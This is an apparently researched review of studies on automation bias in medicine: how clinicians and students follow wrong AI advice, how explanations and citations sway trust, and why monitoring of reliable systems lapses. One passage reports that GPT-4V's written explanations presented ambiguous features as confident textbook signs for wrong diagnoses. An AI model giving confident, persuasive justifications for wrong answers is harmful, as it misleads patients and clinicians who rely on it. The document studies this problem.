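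According to the paper's abstract, students treated explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Explanations didn't cause most of that gap, since students who saw none were already 10.9 points too high on right advice. It is also a little harsh to call the 88.2% reliance on right, explained advice an error, because a student who recognises an argument as sound should rely on it more than the AI's average record warrants. The real problem is the 79.2% reliance on wrong advice, which was also higher than that record warranted.

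Explanations raised students' trust in right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount. The gap between the two columns grew only from 8.1 points to 9.0, so explanations did little to help students tell good advice from bad.

This is close to what Khanna and colleagues' model predicts. In the model, an explanation multiplies the weight a reader gives to the recommended answer by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the reader is persuaded. The model assumes that q is the same on average for right and wrong answers. The averages in the table give a factor of very roughly 1.4 for right answers and 1.2 for wrong ones, so explanations for right answers may have been slightly more convincing. The difference was much too small to protect readers from wrong recommendations.

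Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because students' beliefs moved further after an explanation of wrong advice than after an explanation of right advice. This argument is less persuasive, because right advice often agreed with what a student already thought, so her beliefs had little room to move.

GPT-4o's own confidence would have been little help to the students. It was most confident in roughly half of cases, and in those it was right 74.4% of the time, barely above its overall accuracy.

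### Skin photographs, laypeople and family doctors

*Nature Medicine* published an apparently more reassuring result in August 2026. The earlier preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments with photographs of skin. In the first, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three diagnoses. Participants saw the AI's diagnosis either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images or reasons written by GPT-4V.

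The public responded much as the medical students had. With written reasons, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With the diagnosis alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Adding reasons increased the gain by about five points and the loss by about six and a half, close to the figures in Wuhan. The effects of heat maps and similar images were between those of written reasons and the diagnosis alone.

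Dermatologists had rated every explanation, and their ratings show that laypeople couldn't judge an explanation's quality. When the AI was right, people did better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heat map or a poor set of similar images. The written explanations more often described an ambiguous feature as a textbook sign than described a feature that wasn't in the photograph, which was rare. For example, the AI classified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half didn't match the other. This was roughly true, but it didn't make the mole a melanoma. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

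The AI's right answers made the physicians more accurate, and its wrong answers hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Accuracy improved by 17.7 points with written reasons and 25.8 with a bare diagnosis, though chance could explain the difference. The written reasons seemed to help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons.

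Half the participants in each experiment gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if she was right on some photographs where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 points among the public, which could have been chance, and by 19 points among physicians who received written reasons. The 153 physicians were divided among eight versions of the experiment, or about 19 in each, so 19 points is only three or four doctors. At the end of the task, once everyone had seen the same information, average accuracy didn't depend on the order in either experiment.

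### Can both results be right?

Xu and colleagues think the physicians' expertise protected them. They gave the same task to 320 medical students, and more of the students were deferential. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but a less experienced reader may treat it as part of the evidence. That would reconcile the results, because the participants in Wuhan were students.

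The physicians may also have had too little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. They saw about 380 photographs with wrong advice. At 11.5%, they would have got about 44 of these right on their own, or 11 for each type of explanation. Even if wrong advice had changed a good share of those 11 answers, the effect would have been hard to detect. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice with no change in her accuracy. The students in Wuhan started from about 62%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

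The count of deferential people has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish people the AI misled from people who would have made the same two mistakes without it. Weaker diagnosticians will therefore appear more deferential even if they ignore the AI, and medical students are presumably weaker than practising doctors.

Expertise probably offers some protection. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts, and another in which explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. The tasks also differed in what people needed to check an explanation. A family doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but a student who reads that a patient's cholesterol is above target has to know the target.

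Knowing more didn't protect every student in Wuhan, however. Khanna and colleagues grouped the students by how often their first choice was right and how sure they were of it. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the scores of the more competent but less certain students by 12.4 points, the largest drop of any group. The scores of the less competent but confident students fell by 3.7 points, and this group gained the most from explanations when the AI was right. The subgroups are small, so the differences between them could be partly chance. Still, it makes sense that the competent but unsure students lost the most, since they had correct answers to give up and little confidence in them.

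A better test of expertise needs specialists working on questions they can usually answer.

### Reasons that come with sources

If wrong answers come with written reasons that read as well as those for right answers, one remedy is to check the content and show the result. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits an LLM's answer into single claims, then uses an LLM to compare each claim with retrieved medical text. This can make an unsupported claim stand out even in a well-written paragraph.

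In a 2026 trial with 356 clinicians, atomic fact-checking raised trust from 27% to 67%. But a rate of trust, like a rate of acceptance, doesn't show whether clinicians trusted the right answers. To find that out, researchers need to include wrong recommendations and report trust in them separately. Preferably, they would also record what clinicians do.

This kind of fact-checking can also miss important omissions. Every sentence in an argument for a heart drug may be true and well sourced, but the argument may leave out the patient's kidney problems, which make the drug dangerous for her.

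In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with linked citations, and recorded what clinicians decided when using it. The participants were 46 doctors in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again.

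Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In yesterday's fashion one might stop there, but Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by whether the doctor thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up her answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

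These doctors knew the field and had correct answers, but they abandoned most of those answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Expertise alone evidently doesn't keep people from accepting a well-presented mistake.

The doctors had good reason to go by the citations, though. CORA was right in 84% of the 144 cases in the first column, compared with 67% of the 75 cases in the second. Apparent support was a real sign of accuracy, which is what an explanation should provide. It can still lead people badly astray in the minority of cases where it fails, but overall the doctors relied on it too little. They finished with the right answer in 101 of the 144 supported cases, and would have had it in 121 if they had always adopted CORA's answer.

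The table doesn't prove that the citations caused this, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them. Each doctor also judged the support for herself, so one who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have read the sources more generously. There were only 23 cases. But the result is a good reason not to take a rise in trust as proof that sources make clinicians safer.

### How junior and senior clinicians check

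A citation or a heat map is only useful to someone who examines it, and people examine them in different ways. Zhu and colleagues watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use AICare, a system that predicts risk from a patient's records over many visits. It draws a curve of risk over time and lists the factors that contributed most. Clicking on a factor brings up the patient's measurements, which the clinician can compare with those of other patients. An LLM adds a short written recommendation. Each clinician worked on cases with and without the system.

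Senior clinicians opened more of the underlying data and used it to challenge the prediction, which Zhu and colleagues call adversarial verification. They formed their own view of the patient's condition, then looked for places where the AI's account didn't fit. Disagreement didn't necessarily make them reject the system, and they might reconsider their own view if the data behind a surprising prediction looked plausible. Junior clinicians opened less of the data and relied more on the display to decide which factors to consider and in what order.

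Doctors can reasonably check the tool's list of concerns against their own or use it to decide what to consider, but these uses offer different protection against the tool's errors. A senior doctor who already expects a patient's kidney function to be the main concern will notice if the list omits it. A junior doctor who relies on the list to identify concerns may check every item carefully and still miss the omission, because she has nothing to compare the list with.

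With AICare, clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The extra confidence was an improvement only if they had been underconfident before, since they still made about as many mistakes. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy in either direction. The senior clinicians, who checked the most, tended to take slightly longer over each case than they did without the system.

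## When clinicians follow wrong advice

If an AI lists the wrong disease first, a junior doctor who uses the list to decide what to consider may favor that diagnosis before she has examined the patient. She makes a commission error only if she still favors it after talking to and examining the patient. This often happens, and some of the best evidence on how it happens comes from experiments that didn't involve AI.

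### How a wrong answer survives the examination

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, sent 156 medical students and 44 physicians, one at a time, into a simulated emergency room. The patient, a mannequin that breathed and answered questions, was having a heart attack. He said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness. In one version, the doctor had told him only that it was an emergency. In another, the doctor had wrongly diagnosed a pulmonary embolism. Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes with the patient instead of four, to give them time to test it.

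When the family doctor had offered no diagnosis, 92% of students and 95% of physicians recognised the heart attack. When the doctor had offered the wrong diagnosis, only 27% of students and 65% of physicians did. Of the 38 students who then missed it, 31 gave the family doctor's diagnosis instead. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer heard and adjust too little.

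The wrong diagnosis also changed what the physicians checked for and how they treated the patient. About half of those who heard it ordered a blood test for clots, compared with 17% of those who heard no diagnosis, and 35% examined the patient's legs, where such clots often form, compared with 5%. Only 21% gave nitroglycerine, a drug for heart pain, compared with 76%. The blood test and leg exam are sensible if an embolism is a real possibility, and a negative blood test would have counted against it. But the physicians had only a few minutes, and those who spent them checking for clots would have learned little about the patient's heart.

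The students hardly tested the diagnosis, asking a median of one question specific to embolism. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the right answer. But students who had listed these features of the pain as typical signs of a heart attack on an earlier questionnaire were no more likely than other students to ask about them.

An early answer can also make people stop looking, which doctors call premature closure. The students who heard the correct diagnosis from the patient asked five questions, while the group given no diagnosis asked seven. Stopping early may become a habit because it saves time when the answer is right.

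Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, measured premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, by timing how fast 58 students read written cases. Some cases contained a conspicuous but misleading detail, such as past prostate cancer in a man who actually had cirrhosis. Accuracy was 27% without such a detail and 11% when it came at the start, where it also made students read about 11% faster. Students gave the wrong diagnosis suggested by the detail 33% of the time when it came at the start and 30% when it came at the end. They did not clearly read faster when it came at the end, so stopping early can't be the only cause of these mistakes. The effect may be exaggerated because the researchers told students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct.

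Something similar seems to happen with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

Clinicians can also interpret a case correctly and still follow wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents sometimes classified an image correctly but saw a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4% of these cases, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. The opposite pattern, a wrong classification with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that audited only its residents' image classifications would miss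 the resulting errors in patient plans.

However, clinicians who change their judgment after seeing AI advice are not always deferring to it. The radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* explained why they had revised their ratings of mammograms in response to an AI's output. Some said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, so they had looked at the image again. About as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, and they may not have looked again. When residents became more confident without changing their rating, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

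### Twenty tissue images, judged twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues counted how often pathology experts gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

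The percentage of tumour cells in a sample matters because one common method of reading a tumour's DNA needs at least 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that falls short, the laboratory may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value.

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched from their own side of the threshold to the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgment in 38 (7% of the 560 estimates), a net loss of nine correct classifications. The AI still reduced the mean error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

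Anchoring helps to explain how both can be true. Rosbach and colleagues calculated how much weight participants gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's. When the AI was further from the truth than the participant had been, their final answers followed roughly this formula:

final estimate = 2.2 + 0.64 × own estimate + 0.30 × AI's estimate.

Suppose a pathologist correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI puts it at 50%. Her final estimate will be about 2.2 + 12.8 + 15, or 30%. She has moved only a third of the way towards the AI's figure and may feel that she largely kept to her own view, but her estimate is now above the 25% threshold.

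When the AI was closer to the truth than a participant's first estimate, participants gave it a weight of 0.74, so they seem to have had some sense of when it was right. The difference in weight probably overstates this ability, because the AI is more likely to be closer when the first estimate was unusually bad, and a second look would have improved some of those estimates even without the AI.

The 7% figure looks low partly because it is a share of all estimates, not just those in which wrong advice met a correct first judgment. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images, and participants were right at first in 80 of their 112 estimates of those images. They would then have given up 38 of those 80 correct judgments, nearly half. However, estimates by eye vary from day to day, so some near 25% would have crossed that threshold without any advice, and nobody judged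 the images twice without AI to show how many.

Time pressure didn't make overturned judgments more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors did seem larger under pressure, with final estimates missing the true value by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Both results are weak, because 19 cases are too few to rule out even a near doubling in frequency, and the errors varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference in size. The evidence is clearer that participants relied on the AI more under time pressure. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown for each image differs from the usual time pressure on pathologists, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

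### Planted errors and trained physicians

The pathologists had to judge a quantity that people are bad at judging by eye. A written diagnosis offers more to check, and we might expect a physician who has learned how LLMs fail to check it. Qazi and colleagues tested that expectation in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published as a preprint in 2025 and then in *NEJM AI*.

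The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, Qazi and colleagues had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians could also use conventional resources. None had to open the AI's advice, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

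Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant belonged to, scored each participant's possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

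These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, or 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the top diagnosis. It was probably larger still among physicians who read the advice, since the errors can't have misled anyone who never opened it.

The trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the missed benefit of good advice, because its comparison group received correct AI advice rather than none. Suppose that on a typical affected case, physicians would score 87% with good advice, 70% with none and 59% with bad advice. Of the 28-point gap between the two groups, 17 points would be missed benefit and 11 points would be harm. Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included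 a group with only conventional resources, so a comparison with physicians working without AI is feasible.

The trial shows that physicians remained quite prone to error after 20 hours of training. The course may still have reduced errors, but the trial couldn't test this because every participant had taken it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested an additional remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

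### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that Qazi and colleagues observed the ordinary effect of bad information, which also occurs when the advice comes from a person. The heart-attack experiment supports them. Physicians were 30 points less accurate when the patient repeated a family doctor's wrong diagnosis than when they heard no diagnosis, so the whole drop was harm caused by the wrong diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that wrong advice did about as much damage when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI.

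The disagreement is partly about what automation bias means. In one sense, physicians have it whenever they give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, even if they overrate human advice just as much. In another sense, they have it only if they yield to a machine more readily than to a person. The trial can't test for that because nobody received the same errors from a person.

Even under the first meaning, a drop in accuracy isn't enough to prove bias, since it can be reasonable to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Participants in the trial presumably expected ChatGPT's usual performance and had no reason to think that someone had tampered with its answers. Calling their trust excessive requires evidence that they missed signs of error they could reasonably have caught.

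To separate the effect of bad information from the effect of its coming from an AI, a trial would need two more groups, one given no advice and one given the same wrong recommendations, identically worded but attributed to an experienced colleague. Suppose physicians diagnosed the affected cases correctly 80% of the time with no advice, 55% with the colleague's advice and 50% with the AI's. Bad information would account for 25 points of the loss and the AI source for only five. If the score with the colleague's advice were 75% instead, the AI source would account for 25 of the 30 points lost.

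The trial should also include correct advice, attributed to the AI in some cases and to the colleague in others. If physicians follow the AI more than the colleague whether the advice is right or wrong, they may simply think the AI is more accurate, and they may be right. If the note attributed to the colleague is as polished as the AI's, the trial would not measure any effect of LLMs writing more fluently than people.

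Measuring over-reliance requires a comparison group without advice, because people and AI often make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI followed every conversation and generated diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only 140. When the AI was wrong and its suggestion was visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. That figure alone would overstate over-reliance, because doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time.

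The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a margin of error from 3 points in the opposite direction to 37. Visible advice probably did some harm, but the experiment was too small to be sure. One of the study's three authors is also affiliated with the company that makes the tool. Planted errors, like those in Qazi and colleagues' trial, are less likely to match mistakes doctors would make anyway, so that overlap may be a smaller problem there.

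A study can measure how often clinicians err without AI advice by withholding it on just one case per clinician. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians each chose treatments for several difficult cases, with AI advice on all but one, which the researchers picked at random. Without advice, physicians chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. Counting every error after bad advice as the AI's fault would therefore blame it for many mistakes the physicians would have made anyway.

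### Experience helps, but not enough

The best-known evidence on experience comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI. These were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

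| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. A department head who reviewed only those images would conclude that a beginner with AI is as good as a radiologist in the most experienced group. Radiologists in that group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right.

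These percentages shouldn't be applied to a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study used no real AI product and that the ten correct suggestions were included to make the system credible. The top group had only five radiologists. Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so some of the gap between beginners and experts may reflect how well they read mammograms rather than how easily they follow wrong suggestions.

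The heart-attack experiment avoids that last problem because students and physicians did about equally well when they weren't given a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis lowered the students' performance by 65 points and the physicians' by 30, so experience does appear to protect people from bad advice itself. Of the 23 physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either recognised the heart attack or ordered the ECG that would probably have revealed it, compared with only 54% of the students.

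Experienced pathologists relied less on AI too. In Rosbach and colleagues' analysis, participants with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower on the reliance scale than those with less than five, and the overall average was 0.51. But the least experienced group had only two participants, and relying less on AI also means missing some of its good advice.

Experience did not clearly help in every experiment. In *AISIM*, when an AI tool's top three suggestions were all wrong, having the tool multiplied by 3.8 the odds that participants would match them. If they would have matched them 20% of the time without the tool, they would do so 49% of the time with it. General practitioners, residents and specialist radiologists didn't differ clearly in how closely they matched the suggestions, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

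In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students, who had little experience with patients, heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. The weakest students gained most, though some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt without any help.

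Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than other students did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students couldn't reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. That may be true, but the ratings are poor evidence for it, because a student who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot can correctly report that it influenced her without knowing whether she is now right.

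*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for concern about novices. Among 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy compared with no explanation, and correct ones didn't clearly raise it. In Hayden and colleagues' exercise, however, the weakest students gained from AI. Novices' results seem to depend heavily on how often the advice is right.

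*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer to automated advice more when it is harder to check independently. That may partly explain the lower figure in an older study of ECG machines that *Black Box Warning* describes. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. A doctor can check such a reading by looking at the trace, but a pathologist would have to count tumour cells to check an estimate of them.

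Clinicians with little experience of the task are therefore probably the most vulnerable, especially when they do not have time to check the advice. Among them, those who are capable but unsure may have the most to lose, as the results from Wuhan suggested.

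## How reliance on AI lowers vigilance and may erode skill

Clinicians don't always check an AI's advice, even when they have time. If a program has seemed right on the last 300 films, reading the next one independently feels like wasted effort, and usually it is. Psychologists began studying this problem in radar operators, and later in pilots, decades before hospitals had AI.

### Watching for something rare

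In the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more signals the longer they stayed on watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Servicemen watched a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. It moved one step a second, but at long, irregular intervals it jumped two steps, and the men had to report each double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and they did no better after that. Psychologists call this drop in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

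AHRQ uses the same term for clinicians who become less watchful because an AI rarely makes errors, but that is a different problem. Mackworth's servicemen needed rest, but rest probably won't help a radiologist who has stopped looking closely at unmarked films because the program never seems to miss anything.

People miss rare things even when they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

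Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare in the films the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists from the same clinic read the 100 films as a set, they missed 12%.

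AI can make a rare target even rarer among the cases it leaves unmarked. In the earlier example of routine chest films, one film in 100 showed a nodule, but only one in 892 unmarked films did. Because nodules are about nine times as rare in the unmarked films, a doctor searching those films may miss a larger share of them, even if she doesn't trust the program at all.

Software that removes healthy patients' films from the queue slightly raises the share of the remaining films that show disease. Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of the people in a screening programme have the disease, removing half of the films, all from healthy patients, raises that share only to 0.8%.

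### Sharing attention with a reliable machine

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the participant had to step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant.

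Average reliability was the same in both conditions, so the number of failures doesn't explain the difference. People seem to have stopped watching a system that had behaved the same way for a while. But this happened only when they had other things to do. In a second experiment, participants whose only task was watching the gauges caught nearly all the failures, even when reliability was constant.

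In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency is largely a matter of attention, which people shift from the automated task to the tasks they still have to do themselves. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. The review also describes people who looked directly at information that contradicted the automation and still missed the failure.

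Clinical AI is much like the constant system. The same program reads every film the same way for months, and an emergency doctor with fourteen people waiting has many other things to attend to. But the simulated automation missed at least one fault in eight, and most of the volunteers' failures to notice came within a couple of hours, so the experiment doesn't show what share of errors a doctor would catch in a program that errs once in 200 cases over a year. That share could be lower than 33%, given how often people miss rare things.

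### How trust and checking feed each other

A clinician who trusts a program more tends to check it less. She then finds fewer of its errors, so it looks more reliable and she trusts it even more. This can go on for months without any change in the program.

Suppose a program is wrong in 5 of every 1,000 cases, and a doctor who checks a wrong output notices the error 60% of the time. She finds three errors per 1,000 cases if she checks every case, but only one if she checks a third of them. If she then judges the program by the errors she finds, she will think it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, when the true figure is once in 200.

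She could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors she found by the number of cases she checked, and allowing for the errors she missed. But she would have to keep a tally, and she can't know how many she missed unless someone tells her. Even complete feedback may not be enough, since most physicians in the experiment with false drug labels saw every outcome and still misjudged the labels.

Conversely, a doctor who notices a bad error may trust the program less, check more cases and so find more errors. Commission errors are more likely to have this effect, because follow-up tests usually expose them.

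An omission error leads to no test and no disagreement, so in the hospital's records the man with the missed nodule looks the same as patients whose unmarked films really were clean. A review of every case in which a doctor overrode the program would miss him. The records also wouldn't show whether the doctor had studied his film for a minute or glanced at it.

Most of the evidence, such as the simulator experiments on attention, concerns single steps in this cycle. It is uncertain how far clinicians actually progress through it.

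### When it makes sense not to check

Checking less isn't always a mistake. In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that researchers often infer complacency from a missed failure. A person monitoring several things can't check all of them at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. In their view, she is complacent only if she checks less often than she should, so researchers have to work out how often she should check before they call her complacent.

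This criticism of the simulator experiment is fair. Participants who caught 33% of the failures may have sensibly spent their time on steering and fuel instead. Those with an unpredictable system caught 82% under the same workload, which shows that closer monitoring was possible, but they also had more reason to look. We can't say which group monitored more appropriately without knowing how often participants should have looked.

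A simple calculation gives a standard for clinicians. A check is worth making if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

error rate × chance of catching the error × harm of the error > cost of checking.

To compare the two sides, put the harm in minutes of the clinician's time. Suppose an uncaught error does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes that she could have spent on other patients. If the program is wrong once in 200 cases and she catches 60% of the errors she checks for, a check is worth

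1/200 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 3 minutes.

If a clinician believes that the program is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, a check appears to be worth 0.6 minutes. If the check takes two minutes, she will skip it, and she would be right to if her belief were true. But at the true error rate, checking 1,000 cases takes 2,000 minutes and prevents three errors worth a total of 3,000 minutes, so skipping the checks leaves patients worse off.

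The wrong number can come from the loop. If she counts only the errors she has noticed, and divides them by all the cases she has handled, a check appears to lose value as she makes fewer of them:

| Share of cases she checks | Errors she finds per 1,000 cases | Error rate as it appears to her | Apparent value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 1 in 333 | 1.8 minutes |
| Half | 1.5 | 1 in 667 | 0.9 minutes |
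| A third | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 minutes |

Even a doctor who checks every AI output underestimates the value of checking, because she doesn't count the errors she misses. If each check takes two minutes, she already has a reason to check less often.

How much time a check is worth also depends heavily on the harm of a miss. For an unmarked routine chest film, with one chance in 892 of a nodule, a check is worth about 40 seconds if the harm is set at 1,000 minutes. A missed lung cancer could easily be worse than that, since 1,000 minutes is less than 17 hours. If the harm is set at 10,000 minutes, the check is worth almost seven minutes, which is long enough to read the film properly.

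A clinician could also check too little even if she knows the program's error rate exactly, because checking takes her time but the patient suffers the harm from a missed error. If she responds only to harm she hears about, and she hears about only one missed nodule in ten, a check that is worth three minutes will seem worth only 18 seconds.

### Where clinicians look

Eye-tracking can show whether clinicians search less when they have AI. In the mammography study covered by AuntMinnie, ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. They missed many more cancers after a false all-clear from the AI.

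The readers' eye movements changed much less than their answers. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the cases with missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. That is a drop of about 6%, compared with a 45% relative drop in sensitivity. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on which cases showed this change. AuntMinnie reports it in the cases with missed cancers, while the paper's abstract reports it in healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked.

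The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane thinks these measurements explain the missed cancers. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he writes that the visual search itself contracted. The measurements don't establish this, because the readers could have looked almost as carefully as before but become less willing to call a woman back for more tests.

The healthy cases fit that second explanation. Of those that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. If they had just obeyed the marks, they would have done worse. The AI gave each mark a score out of 100, and readers may have found a low score reassuring. On one healthy mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and two did with it. A general reluctance to call women back would lower false alarms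 and raise misses, and it would barely show up in eye movements.

The drop in sensitivity is also a poor guide to daily work. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test because Taib and colleagues had chosen the cases to include many of its errors. A reader who trusted the AI as much as its usual accuracy warranted would have done badly on these cases.

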